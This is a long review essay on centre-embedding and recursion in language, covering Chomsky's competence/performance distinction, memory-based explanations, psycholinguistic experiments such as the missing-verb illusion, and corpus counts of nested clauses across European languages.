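Two years later, in *Aspects*, Chomsky drew the corresponding distinction between two properties of sentences. A sentence is acceptable if it is natural and a listener understands it at once. It is grammatical if the rules of the language assign it a structure. Acceptability belongs to performance, and an experimenter might measure it by how quickly and accurately people recall a sentence, or by whether they read it with normal intonation. Grammaticality belongs to competence, and Chomsky doubted that anyone would find a conclusive test for it. The phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is hard to follow, but the rules assign it an interpretation in the same way as they do for easier phrases.

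Chomsky concluded that the grammar cannot single out these hard sentences to exclude them, because they share a property of the whole structure. Linguists cannot delete the rules that produce them, because easy sentences need the same rules. Nor can they limit how often a rule applies, because a sentence can become unacceptable through several different rules that each apply once.

A theory of performance has to account for these difficulties. In both left- and right-branching, a listener can finish with one part before starting on the next. When we hear "John's brother's father", we can treat "John's brother" as one person by the time "father" arrives, and forget how the phrase was built. After "Bob thinks that", the main clause needs only the clause that follows. In a nested sentence, unfinished parts accumulate, so limited memory is enough to explain why repeated nesting becomes difficult.

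Chomsky believed, though he did not treat it as established, that self-embedding is harder to understand than other nesting of the same depth. Limited memory does not explain this difference, because an ideal listener with a bounded memory would find both equally hard. He suggested that the mind may have a separate procedure for each type of phrase, and that it cannot easily start a procedure while the same procedure is already running. A listener in the middle of analysing one relative clause would then struggle to begin analysing another. If so, listeners are limited by how their memory works as well as by its size, and extra storage might not help unless it also lets them finish one analysis before they start the next.

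Flat lists, at the other extreme, can be long but easy to understand, as in "John, Bill, Tom, and several of their friends." Miller and Chomsky proposed measuring the work of analysing a sentence by dividing the number of points in its tree, including the words, by the number of words. Four words joined two at a time make a tree with seven points, a ratio of 7/4. Four words in a flat list make a tree with five points, a ratio of 5/4, so the listener has less structure to build for each word.

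Deep nesting does little damage to communication, because it is as hard for speakers as for listeners and both avoid it. Languages also offer alternatives. An English speaker can say "it is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left" instead of "that the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious", and "John's book's cover" instead of "the cover that the book that John has has". Miller and Chomsky thought it reasonable to expect languages to develop such paraphrases, but saw no reason for the rules that produce nesting to disappear, since people use them all the time at shallow depths.

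### Recognising a sentence is easier than finding its structure

A device with bounded memory can recognise left- and right-branching sentences, but working out their full structure takes unbounded memory. Langendoen (1975), in *Finite-State Parsing of Phrase-Structure Languages and the Status of Readjustment Rules*, proved this for the grammars that Chomsky had studied. Four states are enough to recognise sentences such as "Bob thinks that Ann thinks that Bob sleeps". But a device that marks the beginning and end of every clause has to produce "[Bob thinks that [Ann thinks that [Bob sleeps]]]". The closing brackets all come at the end and must equal the opening brackets in number, so the device needs to count without limit. Except for flat lists, a finite device can write out a grammar's complete structures only if the grammar has finitely many structures.

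Chomsky's transducer does not contradict this theorem, because it writes the structure in a code. The code determines the brackets, but no finite device can decode it for structures of unlimited depth. For some grammars, such as those with only unambiguous right-branching, the opening brackets alone are sufficient, and a finite device can write those. English branches in both directions, so in general it needs both opening and closing brackets.

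Langendoen expected people to have the same difficulty and saw signs of it in how they read aloud. In "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", each "that" clause belongs inside the noun phrase before it, but most readers pause after "cat" and after "rat", as if the sentence were three clauses in a row. Chomsky had noticed these misplaced pauses but could not explain them. Langendoen proposed that readers flatten the structure because they cannot keep track of so much embedding. The pauses are weak evidence, however, because a reader who makes them usually still knows that the rat, not the cat, stole the cheese.

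If Langendoen is right, Miller and Chomsky's solution must explain more than they thought. Chomsky's criterion requires speakers to know the structures of sentences, and a finite speaker has too little memory to work out unlimited structures of any kind, nested or not. The gap between what speakers know and what they can do would then affect even sentences that sound natural.

### A limit inside the grammar

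The linguist Victor Yngve, a colleague of Chomsky's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also started from the fact that memory is limited but put the limit in a different place. *A Model and an Hypothesis for Language Structure* (1960) describes a sentence-producing machine that grew out of his work on automatic translation. The machine always expands the leftmost part of a structure first and stores the rest for later. Similarly, a speaker who begins "The man saw the boy" must remember, while saying "the", that a noun and then a verb phrase are still to come. The depth of a word is the number of parts still to come at that point, and the depth of a sentence is that of its deepest word, so "The man saw the boy" has depth two.

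Psychologists had found that people can hold about seven items, give or take two, in immediate memory. Yngve proposed that spoken sentences have the same limit on their depth, and that grammars have evolved to keep sentences within it. He thought English does this by giving each further step of modification a new grammatical label. In "When very clearly projected pictures appeared, they applauded", "projected" is a primary attribute of the noun "pictures", "clearly" is a secondary attribute that modifies "projected", and "very" is a tertiary attribute that modifies "clearly". The labels soon run out, so the grammar itself prevents a speaker from going too deep. Yngve exempted algebra from the hypothesis because it is a written language whose users can store intermediate results on paper. By his count, even the short equation (AB + C)D = E has depth seven.

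Yngve's depth measure treats left- and right-branching differently. A speaker can keep extending "He cried because she hit him because he called her names", since only the next clause is left to produce. The reverse order, "Because because he called her names, she hit him, he cried", is hopeless. Miller and Chomsky objected that Yngve's machine models only the speaker. A listener who built structures from the words upwards would instead find long right-branching difficult, and they saw no reason for languages to suit speakers at the expense of listeners. They also pointed out that Turkish and Japanese branch mostly to the left, and that the deep sentences people cannot understand all involve nesting. Long lists are easy to understand, although their depth should make them hard. Yngve avoided this problem only by classifying lists as right-branching, which Miller and Chomsky considered arbitrary.

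These are good objections to the way Yngve measured depth. But his proposal also reveals a weakness in Chomsky's argument that a grammar cannot exclude only the hard sentences. Yngve's general method for excluding them was to give a category a new label each time it reappears and to provide no rule for the last label. To cap the grammar for Ann and Bob at nine layers of "thinks that", we would replace S with ten symbols, S0 to S9, and allow each to introduce only the next. The grammar would grow from four rules to twenty-one. Labels for total depth could also exclude sentences that are hard because several different rules each apply once. A grammar can therefore exclude the hard sentences, but it needs many more rules to do so, and Chomsky's case against this approach rests on simplicity.

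The two approaches make different predictions about a speaker with pencil and paper. If a limit on spoken sentences comes from the grammar, the speaker should still reject sentences that exceed it, just as extra time does not make "every some dog" acceptable. If the limit comes from memory, the speaker should be able to understand those sentences.

### Does the distinction protect the theory from evidence?

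Defenders of an unbounded grammar can blame memory whenever people reject a deeply nested sentence. Christiansen (1994) argues in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds* that the distinction between competence and performance protects linguistic theories from contrary evidence, and that linguists should give it up if they want to make claims about psychology. He cites a 1981 passage in which Chomsky discusses experiments that contradict a grammar combined with a theory of processing. Chomsky called it a fallacy to blame the grammar in such cases, because linguists have independent evidence for the grammar and none for the theory of processing.

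Christiansen replies that this independent evidence consists of speakers' judgements, and that linguists use those selectively too. If speakers reject "sandwich a ate John", linguists take this as a fact about competence. If speakers reject a sentence with two layers of centre-embedding, as they did in a 1968 study, linguists attribute it to performance. The experimenter asks the same question in both cases, and only the theory under test determines which answers count as evidence about competence. Christiansen calls this the Chomskyan competence paradox. Linguists also attribute some restrictions on moving words out of clauses to competence, although others have explained these restrictions, like the difficulty of centre-embedding, by how people process sentences.

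The history of the subject gives this complaint some force. In 1956 Chomsky suggested that speakers read a grammatical sentence with normal intonation, even if it is nonsense, and an ungrammatical string with a falling tone on each word. Miller later found that people read centre-embedded sentences like lists of unrelated phrases. By 1965 Chomsky had separated grammaticality from any such test. Christiansen describes a similar change in the case of an idea Miller and Chomsky outlined in 1963, that sentences involving more grammatical operations should take longer to process. In his account, experiments in the 1960s found no such simple relation, and linguists loosened the connection between grammar and processing instead of giving up the grammars.

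Christiansen is right that judgements alone cannot separate competence from performance. But a linguist who blames memory for speakers' trouble with a sentence is committed to further claims. Speakers should also have trouble with other sentences that put the same load on memory, whether or not they contain relative clauses. Most importantly, they should have less trouble when the load is reduced. The appeal to memory protects the theory from evidence only if the linguist refuses to accept these consequences.

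Psychologists also apply the distinction to abilities other than language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to comparisons of people with machines, where failing one test does not necessarily mean that a capacity is missing.

### Is it like ignoring friction?

Chomsky often defended his approach by comparing it to Galileo's physics. Linguistic theory, he wrote in 1965, is concerned with an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and has no limits of memory or attention. Galileo likewise explained the swing of real pendulums by describing one that meets no air resistance. In *Generative linguistics*, a philosopher's defence of Chomsky's method, Collins (2023) thinks that the comparison is only partly right. A pendulum without air resistance is still a pendulum, but a speaker reduced to a grammar cannot speak or listen, and Chomsky insisted that a generative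 grammar is not a model of a speaker. Collins concludes that linguists should describe their subject as one component of a real mind rather than as an ideal speaker. What speakers do results from the interaction of that component with others.

Collins then argues that the component has no limit. If people stop coping with relative clauses at the third layer, writing that limit into the rule would have no effect on ordinary speech, because nobody gets that far "unless a speaker finds herself studying linguistics". It would also make the rule more complicated, much as in Kornai's calculation about the word "great-", without covering everyday cases any better. Collins would keep the rule as it is and let something else restrict its use.

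Collins supports this with the string "Men women cats dogs bit like marry hate pets", which looks like a random list of words. Marking the clauses, as in "men [women [cats [dogs bit] like] marry] hate pets", shows that it has a definite meaning. Dogs bit the cats, the cats like the women, the women marry the men, and the men hate pets. To understand the string, the reader needs to know only where the clauses begin and end. Collins argues that if it were ungrammatical, every existing account of relative clauses would be wrong, because they all generate it.

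Collins also argues against the view that people learn how deeply they can embed phrases and clauses from the sentences they hear. Children rarely hear multiple embedding of any kind, he says, so on this view people should have similar limits for every construction. But they can extend "the boy behind the girl behind the man" much further than centre-embedded relative clauses. This is a good argument against the idea that experience alone sets the limit. Experience and memory could still set it together, since these constructions put very different demands on memory.

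The argument from simplicity also has a gap, because it assumes that a speaker has a rule and that a limit would have to be added to it. Christiansen suggests that people are more like a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable connections, with no list of rules separate from the machinery that processes sentences. The limit in such a system follows from how the system works, and removing it would require additions. Which description is simpler therefore depends on what kind of device a speaker is, which is the question the argument was supposed to answer.

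### What more memory should do

Experiments can test Miller and Chomsky's claim that speakers improve with memory aids more directly than the rest of their account. The claim predicts that people who fail to understand a deeply nested sentence will understand it, without being taught about such sentences, when they can see it written down, take their time and make notes. Someone whose knowledge was like M\* would fail even with unlimited paper.

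Christiansen accepts that people improve, but he doubts that the improvement reveals a hidden knowledge of language. Ordinary listening is fast and effortless, whereas working out a doubly nested sentence on paper is slow and deliberate. He compares it to recovering from "The horse raced past the barn fell", where the reader takes "raced" for the main verb, gets stuck at "fell" and has to start again. In both cases, he argues, the language system stops and general reasoning takes over. He also cites an experiment by Miller and the psychologist Stephen Isard in which people repeatedly heard the same material and tried to recall it. Their recall of centre-embedded sentences improved, but their recall of random strings of words improved about three times as much, even though nobody would conclude that they had an underlying competence in random strings.

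This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because repetition is practice, and Miller and Chomsky's prediction concerns extra memory without practice. People can also memorise a string of words without knowing who did what to whom, so better recall is weak evidence that they have found the structure. Christiansen's general point is harder to answer. Someone who easily understands one layer of embedding could use ordinary reasoning to work out a second, by pairing the last noun with the first verb and continuing outwards. They would then improve with pencil and paper even if the system behind their everyday speech were like M\*. The comparison with arithmetic does not help here, because arithmetic on paper is entirely deliberate reasoning.

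Extra memory may not be the right kind of help, either. Collins favours a proposal by the linguist Janet Fodor and her colleagues, who trace much of the difficulty of centre-embedding to the rhythm of the sentence. Listeners use rhythm to group words, and most nested sentences divide into parts of very uneven length. "The pipes / the unlicensed plumber the new janitor reluctantly assisted tried to repair / burst" has a short beginning, a long middle and a single word at the end. A nested sentence is easier to follow when the three parts are of similar length, as in "The rusty old ceiling pipes / the plumber my dad trained fixed / continue to leak ..." Both sentences have two layers of embedding, so the degree m is the same. If Fodor and her colleagues are right, m is at best a rough guide to difficulty. Paper might then help mainly by letting a reader regroup the words, and better phrasing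 might help a listener who has no paper.

A useful experiment would therefore have to measure more than improvement. It should test whether people can tell who did what to whom, because that requires understanding the sentence's structure and not just recalling its words. It should give the same time and paper to people reading ungrammatical strings of equal length, to see whether the aids help with those as well. It could also use an illusion that Collins describes, involving a nested sentence about a novel that an author, whom a publisher had recently fired, "had typed quickly". Without those three words, the sentence has three subjects and only two verbs, but people find it more acceptable than the complete version. Given enough time and paper, someone who has the rules and lacks only workspace should come to prefer the complete version, while someone who merely becomes more tolerant of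 long sentences should accept both.

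## Experiments on people with nested sentences

Miller and Chomsky cited no experiment when they claimed that memory aids help people with hard sentences. Within a year, psychologists began testing people on nested sentences to find out how many layers they can follow and what stops them from following more.

### How quickly understanding fails

In 1964 Miller and Isard compared people's memory for self-embedded sentences with their memory for right-branching equivalents. For example, the right-branching equivalent of "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died" is "the dog bit the cat that chased the rat that died". Larkin and Burns (1977) report in *Sentence comprehension and memory for embedded structure* that memory dropped sharply once a sentence had more than one embedded clause, which is also the point at which such sentences disappear from ordinary language. By contrast, according to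 *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?*, people find right-branching phrases like "the dog on the sidewalk near the tree by the house" only slightly harder with each addition.

People can remember words without understanding them. *Observations with self-embedded sentences* (Blumenthal, 1966) tested people's understanding of sentences with more than one layer of self-embedding. Participants treated each sentence as an ungrammatical version of one with a single embedding. For example, a reader might take "the rat the cat the dog bit chased died" to mean that a cat and a dog bit and chased a rat, which died.

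Miller and Isard suggested instead that a listener works like a computer program that interrupts a routine to run the same routine on an inner clause, then returns to where it left off. People would get lost when too many interrupted routines are waiting. Blumenthal concluded that this idea was irrelevant to how untrained people handle nested sentences, since they do not take the sentences to have clauses within clauses within clauses.

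Other psychologists measured understanding by asking for paraphrases, collecting judgements of acceptability and testing how efficiently people read. Larkin and Burns report that in all these studies understanding follows a similar pattern to recall.

### Nesting without grammar

Nested sentences differ from right-branching ones in more than memory load, so comparing them cannot show that memory causes the difficulty. Larkin and Burns tried to separate memory from language. In five groups, 79 students listened to lists of four, six, eight or ten items at about one item per second. One group heard only digits, another letters followed by digits, and another nouns followed by verbs. The students had to report the items in pairs, the first with the last, the second with the second from last, and so on. On hearing "3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 4", a student should answer 3 and 4, 8 and 9, 5 and 1. A listener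 has to match nouns and verbs in the same way to understand a centre-embedded sentence.

A fourth group heard real sentences and broke them down into simple ones. The sentence "The testimony that the sermon quoted distorted the lesson" counts as four items, two nouns and two verbs, and has one layer of embedding. A sentence with ten items has four layers. Larkin and Burns chose words whose meanings gave little help in matching nouns to verbs, so this sentence would make as much sense if the testimony did the quoting and the sermon did the distorting.

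Each group's score was its pairing efficiency, which is twice the number of correct pairs divided by the number of items the student recalled. A student who puts every recalled item in the correct pair scores 1.

| What the students heard | 4 items | 6 items | 8 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | .95 | .84 | .72 | .57 |
| Letters, then digits | .91 | .78 | .61 | .51 |
| Nouns, then verbs | .89 | .62 | .51 | .47 |
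| Sentences | .87 | .55 | .52 | .51 |

The students got worse at pairing digits as the lists grew, even though digits have no grammar and the experimenters had explained the rule and given them practice. This shows that people can know a nesting rule perfectly and still be unable to apply it beyond a few layers, as Miller and Chomsky supposed was true of English speakers. The experiment did not test whether English speakers know such a rule in the first place.

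The results for sentences are worse than they look, because guessing also gets some pairs right. Someone who matches n nouns with n verbs at random has one chance in n of being right about each noun, so they get one pair right on average, however large n is. The students who heard sentences averaged 1.69 pairs right out of two with one layer of embedding and 1.25 out of three with two layers. With three and four layers they averaged 1.09 and 1.04, barely more than guessing would give.

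Larkin and Burns concluded that an overloaded short-term memory is enough to explain why people fail to understand nested sentences. Their main evidence is that students who heard sentences did no worse than those who heard bare nouns and verbs, so the grammar added no reliable difficulty. But the students who heard sentences did no better either, even though they had connecting words and expressive intonation to help them. If they also had a mental grammar that links nouns to verbs automatically, one would expect it to give them some advantage over those applying an arbitrary rule to a list.

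Larkin and Burns also doubted that the step from one layer to two is special, because scores for digits decline smoothly. Scores for sentences, however, fall from .87 to .55 at the second layer and then hardly change, since students who are already guessing cannot do much worse. A statistical test showed no reliable difference between the groups in how fast their scores declined, but with about sixteen students in each group it could easily have missed one.

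Even with one embedding, the students misinterpreted nearly 15 per cent of the sentences. They could almost always recall the individual words but mixed up which noun went with which verb. Larkin and Burns suggested that in conversation people rely on context, expectations and rhythm, which earlier researchers had regarded as mere conveniences. Meaning helped with two embeddings, where students did better on sentences whose nouns and verbs fitted together naturally in only some combinations.

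The way human memory works may matter as much as its size. In Dutch subordinate clauses, a string of nouns can come before a string of verbs in the same order, roughly "Jan Piet Marie saw help swim", where Jan saw, Piet helped and Marie swam. German nests the pairs, as in "Jan Piet Marie swim help saw". A stack, which returns the most recently stored item first, suits the German order but cannot handle the Dutch one. Yet when the linguist Emmon Bach and his colleagues compared Dutch and German speakers in 1986, they found no difference with one level of embedding, and with more levels the Dutch speakers did better. The researchers argued that people do not use a stack as their basic memory for sentences. If so, giving a listener more memory would not mean giving them a bigger stack.

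### The missing verb

In the illusion that Collins described, people prefer a nested sentence with one of its verbs removed. Janet Fodor, who also proposed the explanation based on rhythm, noticed it first. One sentence used to study it is "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent over was cleaning every ..." Without "was cleaning every week", the sentence is ungrammatical because "the maid" has no verb. In a 1999 questionnaire study by the psychologists Edward Gibson and James Thomas, people rated sentences with this gap no worse than complete ones. Christiansen and the psychologist Maryellen MacDonald found that people rated the sentences with the gap better, even when the two versions were equally long. French speakers also prefer the version with the gap.

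Gibson had proposed in 1998 that listeners use memory to keep track of each part of a sentence they still expect, and that each part takes up more memory the longer they wait for it. Gibson and Thomas measured the wait in memory units, one for each person or thing mentioned since the listener first expected that part. By the time we hear "the service", we expect three verbs and two silent positions, one for what the maid cleans and one for whom the service sends.

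- They assumed that the main verb, "was well decorated", costs nothing.
- The maid's verb and the silent position in her clause cost two units each, because both the maid and the service have been mentioned since we began to expect them.
- The service's verb and its silent position cost one unit each.

The total is six units. If that is too many, the listener drops the expectation that takes up the most units, which is the clause about the maid, at four. This explains why the middle verb in particular can be left out without people noticing.

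Gibson revised the theory in 2000. In the revised version, each expected verb takes up the same amount of memory, and the difficulty comes mainly from connecting a verb to nouns that came much earlier. On this account, readers do not forget the middle verb, and the shortened sentence is easier because it requires fewer connections.

Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, tested both versions in seven experiments that timed people reading one word at a time or recorded their eye movements. They used sentences like "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", with and without "hurt". If readers have forgotten that the craftsman needs a verb, they will take "hurt" as the main verb and get stuck at "supervised" or just after it. Without "hurt", they will take "supervised" as the main verb and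 read on without trouble. The revised theory also predicts that people will read the end of the complete sentence more slowly.

In each experiment, English speakers read the end of the complete sentence more slowly than the end of the ungrammatical one, as both theories predict. German speakers instead slowed down at the main verb when the middle verb was missing, so they evidently still expected one.

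Vasishth and colleagues considered two explanations for the difference between German and English readers. One is that German requires commas around relative clauses, so readers might get by with counting them. But the illusion remained when the experimenters added commas to the English sentences and tested 50 students in Michigan and 41 in Dundee. The other is that German puts the verb at the end of every subordinate clause, so German speakers get much more practice than English speakers at waiting for a verb and become good at it. Both explanations may be partly right, since German readers have also had years of practice in using commas.

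Better memory among German speakers does not explain the difference, because the same people respond differently in different languages. Frank and Ernst (2018) found that the same Dutch speakers judge nested sentences differently in Dutch and English. Frank, Ernst and colleagues (2021), in *The missing-VP effect in readers of English as a second language*, summarise earlier findings that Dutch and German readers fall for the missing-VP illusion in English but not in their own language. Frank and Ernst proposed that difficulty depends on both working memory and the properties of the language.

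Even the idea that people forget part of the sentence may not hold in every language. Mandarin speakers accept sentences that are missing a noun instead of a verb. If they had simply forgotten the middle verb, they would leave it unconnected to the rest of the sentence. But *The timecourse of "under/connected" thematic relations in center-embedding illusions* (2025) points out that they connect the words too much, giving words more roles than the sentence allows. The paper compares forgetting with another explanation, in which people confuse similar parts of the sentence and then repair the resulting error.

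Expectation matters within a single language too. Medical Xpress' *Cognitive scientists develop new model explaining difficulty in language comprehension* (2022) describes a theory meant to improve on two earlier models, each of which explained one type of difficulty but did not fully match people's behaviour. The theory's inventors changed only the opening noun of a sentence. According to Neuroscience News' *A New Model Explains Difficulty in Language Comprehension*, they predicted that a sentence would be easier if it began with the common phrase "The fact that" than with the rarer "The report that", and readers' response times matched this prediction. Both sentences have the same degree of embedding, so difficulty does not depend on the degree of embedding alone.

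The illusion is awkward for Miller and Chomsky's device M, which could run out of workspace on a grammatical sentence but, unlike English readers, could never accept an ungrammatical one. Speakers could still know the rules, because a device that sometimes loses track of what it expects would make the same mistake, but they must then lack something besides workspace. The results from Dutch and German are more of a problem, because on Miller and Chomsky's account a person with a given amount of memory should get stuck at much the same depth in each language they know well. Christiansen's account, in which practice shapes the whole system and there is no separate list of rules, predicts such differences directly, and researchers have built small neural networks that reproduce both the English and the German results.

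### More memory or more teaching?

To test Miller and Chomsky's prediction, an experimenter has to change how much memory people have available without teaching them anything. Most experimenters have changed both the memory and the teaching, or only the teaching.

In 1967 Walter Stolz taught people how nested sentences are constructed. Larkin and Burns report that this did not radically improve the learners' understanding, as one would expect if they already knew the rule and lacked only the memory to apply it. In 1974 Maija Blaubergs and Martin Braine also taught people the structure of self-embedded sentences, then asked them questions about new ones. These people understood nested sentences as well as right-branching ones until the sentences contained three or more subject–object phrases. The limit that remained after teaching looks like a limit of memory. But Blaubergs and Braine had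 no untaught group in this comparison, and Larkin and Burns object that the two kinds of sentence differ in more than the demands they make on memory.

At least by reputation, Roy Freedle and Marlys Craun came closest to the right experiment. Larkin and Burns wrote that people may improve somewhat when they have time to rehearse and "written aids to memory", but the original report describes a different kind of aid. In *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids*, Craun and Freedle (1969) gave one group specially structured self-embedded sentences, which were meant to help them discover the structure of more complex ones. This group was much better at identifying the subject and object of each verb, and many of its members got perfect scores. People who had not seen these sentences first scored close to the minimum possible. Freedle and Craun (1970) published a short version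 in a journal under the same title.

These aids were more like instruction than extra memory. They gave people examples to learn from but no more room to store a half-finished sentence, so the improvement does not confirm Miller and Chomsky's prediction. One could reply that a few examples are too little to teach a rule of grammar, so they must have reminded people of one they already had. But if memory capacity was the only obstacle, it's hard to see how a reminder could help so much, since the examples left that capacity unchanged.

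But memory did matter once people had seen examples. Larkin and Burns gave their sentence group four nested sentences as examples, one of each length, based on Freedle and Craun's materials. Those students heard each test sentence once, without paper, and could only guess when there were three layers. Many of Craun and Freedle's subjects, who had written aids, made no mistakes. The two experiments used different sentences and scoring, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people need both examples and the chance to work at their own pace.

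Having a nested sentence in writing does not seem to be enough for people to understand it. In one of the experiments by Vasishth and colleagues, 47 students in Michigan saw each whole sentence on a screen and could reread it for as long as they liked before answering a yes-or-no question about it. They were right about 55 per cent of the time for complete nested sentences, where guessing would give 50. Readers in the other English experiments, who saw one word at a time and could not look back, scored between 54 and 58 per cent. People could also study the sentences freely in Gibson and Thomas's questionnaire, and the illusion persisted.

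This is the best evidence against the memory-aid prediction, but it has limits. Vasishth and colleagues used the questions only to check that people were reading for meaning, and they warned against drawing conclusions from the answers. Students who wanted to finish the experiment had little reason to puzzle over a difficult sentence, and they had nothing to write with. Still, Miller and Chomsky's prediction concerned what people already know. If ordinary readers knew the rule and lacked only memory, keeping the sentence on the screen should have helped them more than it did.

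Training over several days gives clearer gains. In *White matter brain structure predicts language performance and learning success*, Sánchez, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) analysed an experiment in which 28 German speakers listened to 66 centre-embedded sentences on each of four days. Half the sentences had one layer of embedding and half had two. After each sentence, they answered a question about who did what, then saw a smiling face if they were right or a frowning face if they were wrong. Their understanding of double embeddings improved significantly, but they were already so good at single embeddings on the first day that they had little room to improve.

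When listeners gave a wrong answer, they heard the sentence again, saw it on the screen, and answered a different question. The procedure can't show whether seeing the words helps, because listeners also heard them a second time and the experimenters scored only the first answers. Listeners who understood double embeddings better at the start showed certain patterns of brain connection more strongly, mainly between regions involved in working memory rather than the classical language areas. This supports the view that memory limits people at first. Practice still helped, but the experimenters could not tell whether it taught people rules, improved their use of memory, or made them better at this kind of question.

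Another study tried to separate memory from knowledge directly. *An Event-Related Potentials Study on the Syntactic Transfer Effect of Late Language Learners* summarises the experiment, which compared native English speakers at the same school who had high or low grades in English. The students with low grades were much worse at understanding sentences with complex noun phrases. The experimenter then gave memory training to some of these students, and practice and explicit instruction in understanding the sentences to others. Memory training improved only recall, while practice and instruction improved both recall and understanding.

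This result suggests that the weaker students lacked knowledge rather than memory, which contradicts Chomsky's assumption that every native speaker has obviously mastered the grammar. But the memory training may have taught them to store these sentences without increasing their working memory. If so, the training resembles the repeated listening in Miller and Isard's experiment.

People can learn to handle deeper nesting, which might mean that they had the rule all along, or equally that they learn such rules quickly, whatever they knew before. McCoy, Culbertson and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite use of finite means?*, taught people a small artificial language with centre-embedding, using examples with at most two levels. Those who learned the pattern for the lengths they had seen also extended it to deeper sequences, though they could not have known the language beforehand. Craun and Freedle's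 subjects may likewise have generalised a new rule of English from a handful of model sentences.

McCoy and colleagues offer some support for Chomsky's criterion. After lessons with up to two levels of embedding, their learners accepted deeper sentences, as one would expect if people prefer rules without a built-in limit. But a preference in learning leaves open whether people have formed such a rule for English relative clauses, where few speakers hear even two levels.

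Blumenthal's result is the most direct evidence on whether people have the recursive rule but too little memory to apply it fully. If they do, they should lose track of some of the noun-verb pairs, or give up. Blumenthal's subjects instead took sentences with more than one embedded clause for faulty versions of sentences with only one, as people would if their grammar stopped at one layer. A defender of the unbounded rule can say that the subjects first ran out of memory and then used a simpler rule to make sense of what was left, and Blumenthal's result doesn't rule this out.

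## Nesting in recorded speech, writing and fieldwork

Experimenters usually write their own test sentences, and few people would say anything like them unprompted. Linguists avoid this problem by counting the layers of nesting in a corpus, a collection of speech or writing that people produced for their own purposes.

### How deep people go

Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 examples of clauses centre-embedded more than one layer deep, taken from English, Finnish, French, German, Latin, Swedish and Danish. None went deeper than three layers, and almost none came from speech.

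*Recursion in pragmatics* (Levinson, 2013) reports that the corpora contained no example with three layers. The thirteen known cases come from historical texts that Karlsson and earlier scholars searched by hand. For speech, Karlsson had three examples with two layers and none with three. Levinson describes the thirteen as the total for all of Western literature. Nobody can have checked that, but three-layer examples are certainly very rare.

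Linguists and psychologists most often discuss sentences like "the rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt", in which the rat is the object of "killed" and the cat is the object of "chased". Karlsson found no sentence with two nested relative clauses of this kind. He also disputes Chomsky's 1965 view that self-embedding is more complex than nesting clauses of different types.

Karlsson thinks multiple centre-embedding arose with written language, in the elaborate sentences of Aristotle, Cicero and Livy. This could support Miller and Chomsky's view that limited memory restricts nesting, because paper aids memory and writers nest more deeply than speakers. But Greek and Latin authors also passed on the long, nested sentence as a style to imitate, so teaching may partly explain the difference. Writers manage only one more layer than speakers, a small gain given unlimited paper, although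 they have good reason to stop early if they expect readers to struggle.

*Self-embedding and complexity in oral registers*, a study of spoken German, found that speakers embed more deeply in public than in private conversation. The depth of embedding in a corpus therefore depends partly on the settings in which linguists recorded it.

### Rare compared with what?

Right-branching sentences nest more deeply, but they also become rare quickly as depth increases. According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, each further level is about seven times less frequent than the one before, up to the fourth or fifth. At that rate, for every million sentences with one level, only about 400 would have five. Right-branching puts little strain on memory, and no rule of English forbids a sixth "that", so the rarity of a structure is not enough to show that anything prohibits it.

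Levinson had taken Karlsson's counts to undermine the idea that describing languages requires more than a finite automaton. In *Recursive Misrepresentations* (2013), Legate, Pesetsky and Yang object that a count means little unless we know what count to expect, and they cite a study by the linguist Markus Bader that worked out the expected count for German.

German writers can leave a relative clause next to its noun in the middle of a sentence or move it to the end, as English speakers sometimes do in "A man came in who knew Ann". If the relative clause contains another one, the writer makes this choice twice, which gives four possible arrangements. Double centre-embedding is the arrangement with both clauses in the middle, and it is very rare. Trotzke, Bader and Frazier (2013), in *Third Factors and the Performance Interface in Language Design*, report 351 examples in 1.28 billion words.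 Legate and colleagues give the number as 423 in 92 million sentences, out of 2,157 sentences with any of the four arrangements.

Bader found that German writers left an inner relative clause in the middle of the outer one about as often when the outer clause was itself in the middle of the sentence as when it was at the end. If a rule barred double centre-embedding, writers would never have left the inner clause in the middle when the outer clause was also there. Double centre-embedding is rare in German mostly because writers seldom put one relative clause inside another at all.

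The same reasoning explains why three layers are almost absent from Bader's corpus. Only 23 of the sentences had three or more relative clauses. If writers kept each clause in the middle at the same rate as before, about two of the 23 would have all three clauses in the middle. Finding none would not be surprising, so even a corpus this large is too small to test for a limit at three layers.

*On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) is the largest count and covers embedding of every kind. It used software to analyse about 536 million sentences from Wikipedia and news sites in 17 languages. The number of sentences fell smoothly as depth increased, with no sharp cut-off in the range examined, up to twenty layers. Some of the deepest examples were errors, such as tables that the software had mistaken for sentences.

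Blasi and colleagues also took sentences with at least eight embedded clauses and compared each with 100 random rearrangements of its clauses. The real sentences were not consistently shallower, so writers of complicated sentences do not seem to avoid depth. Clauses did get shorter the deeper they were, by roughly a quarter per layer in German, which suggests that deeper embedding is somewhat harder. The study is good evidence against a general limit on embedding, but the software did not separate centre-embedding from right-branching, so there may still be a limit on centre-embedding, the kind that needs a stack.

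### Nested conversations

Levinson reports that questions and answers in conversation can nest at least six layers deep. For example, a customer asks for a bottle of beer, the assistant asks whether the customer is twenty-one, the customer says no, and the assistant refuses the original request. The second question and its answer sit between the first question and its answer, like one clause inside another. Levinson argues that if people can keep six questions open, limited memory does not easily explain why they stop at two layers in spoken sentences.

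Legate and colleagues reply that people can hold two conversations at once without a rule for nesting them. Questions and answers can also cross, as when someone asks where their keys are and hears "Oh, are you ready to leave now? They're on the kitchen table." It is also unclear whether deep nesting in conversation is easy. If the customer first asks whether twenty-one is the drinking age, the exchange ends "Yes", "No", "No", and it is hard to tell which question each answer belongs to. It becomes clear if the speakers instead say "Unfortunately, I'm not twenty-one yet" and "Sorry, I can't sell you a beer". Meaning helps people match answers to questions, much as it helped Larkin and Burns's students match nouns to verbs. Levinson's comparison therefore does not rule out memory as the cause of the limit on nesting in sentences.

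### A language without embedding?

The counts from European languages measure how deeply people embed in languages that clearly allow embedding. Fieldwork in the Amazon raised the possibility of a language with no embedding, at a time when some linguists were claiming that recursion is what makes human language special.

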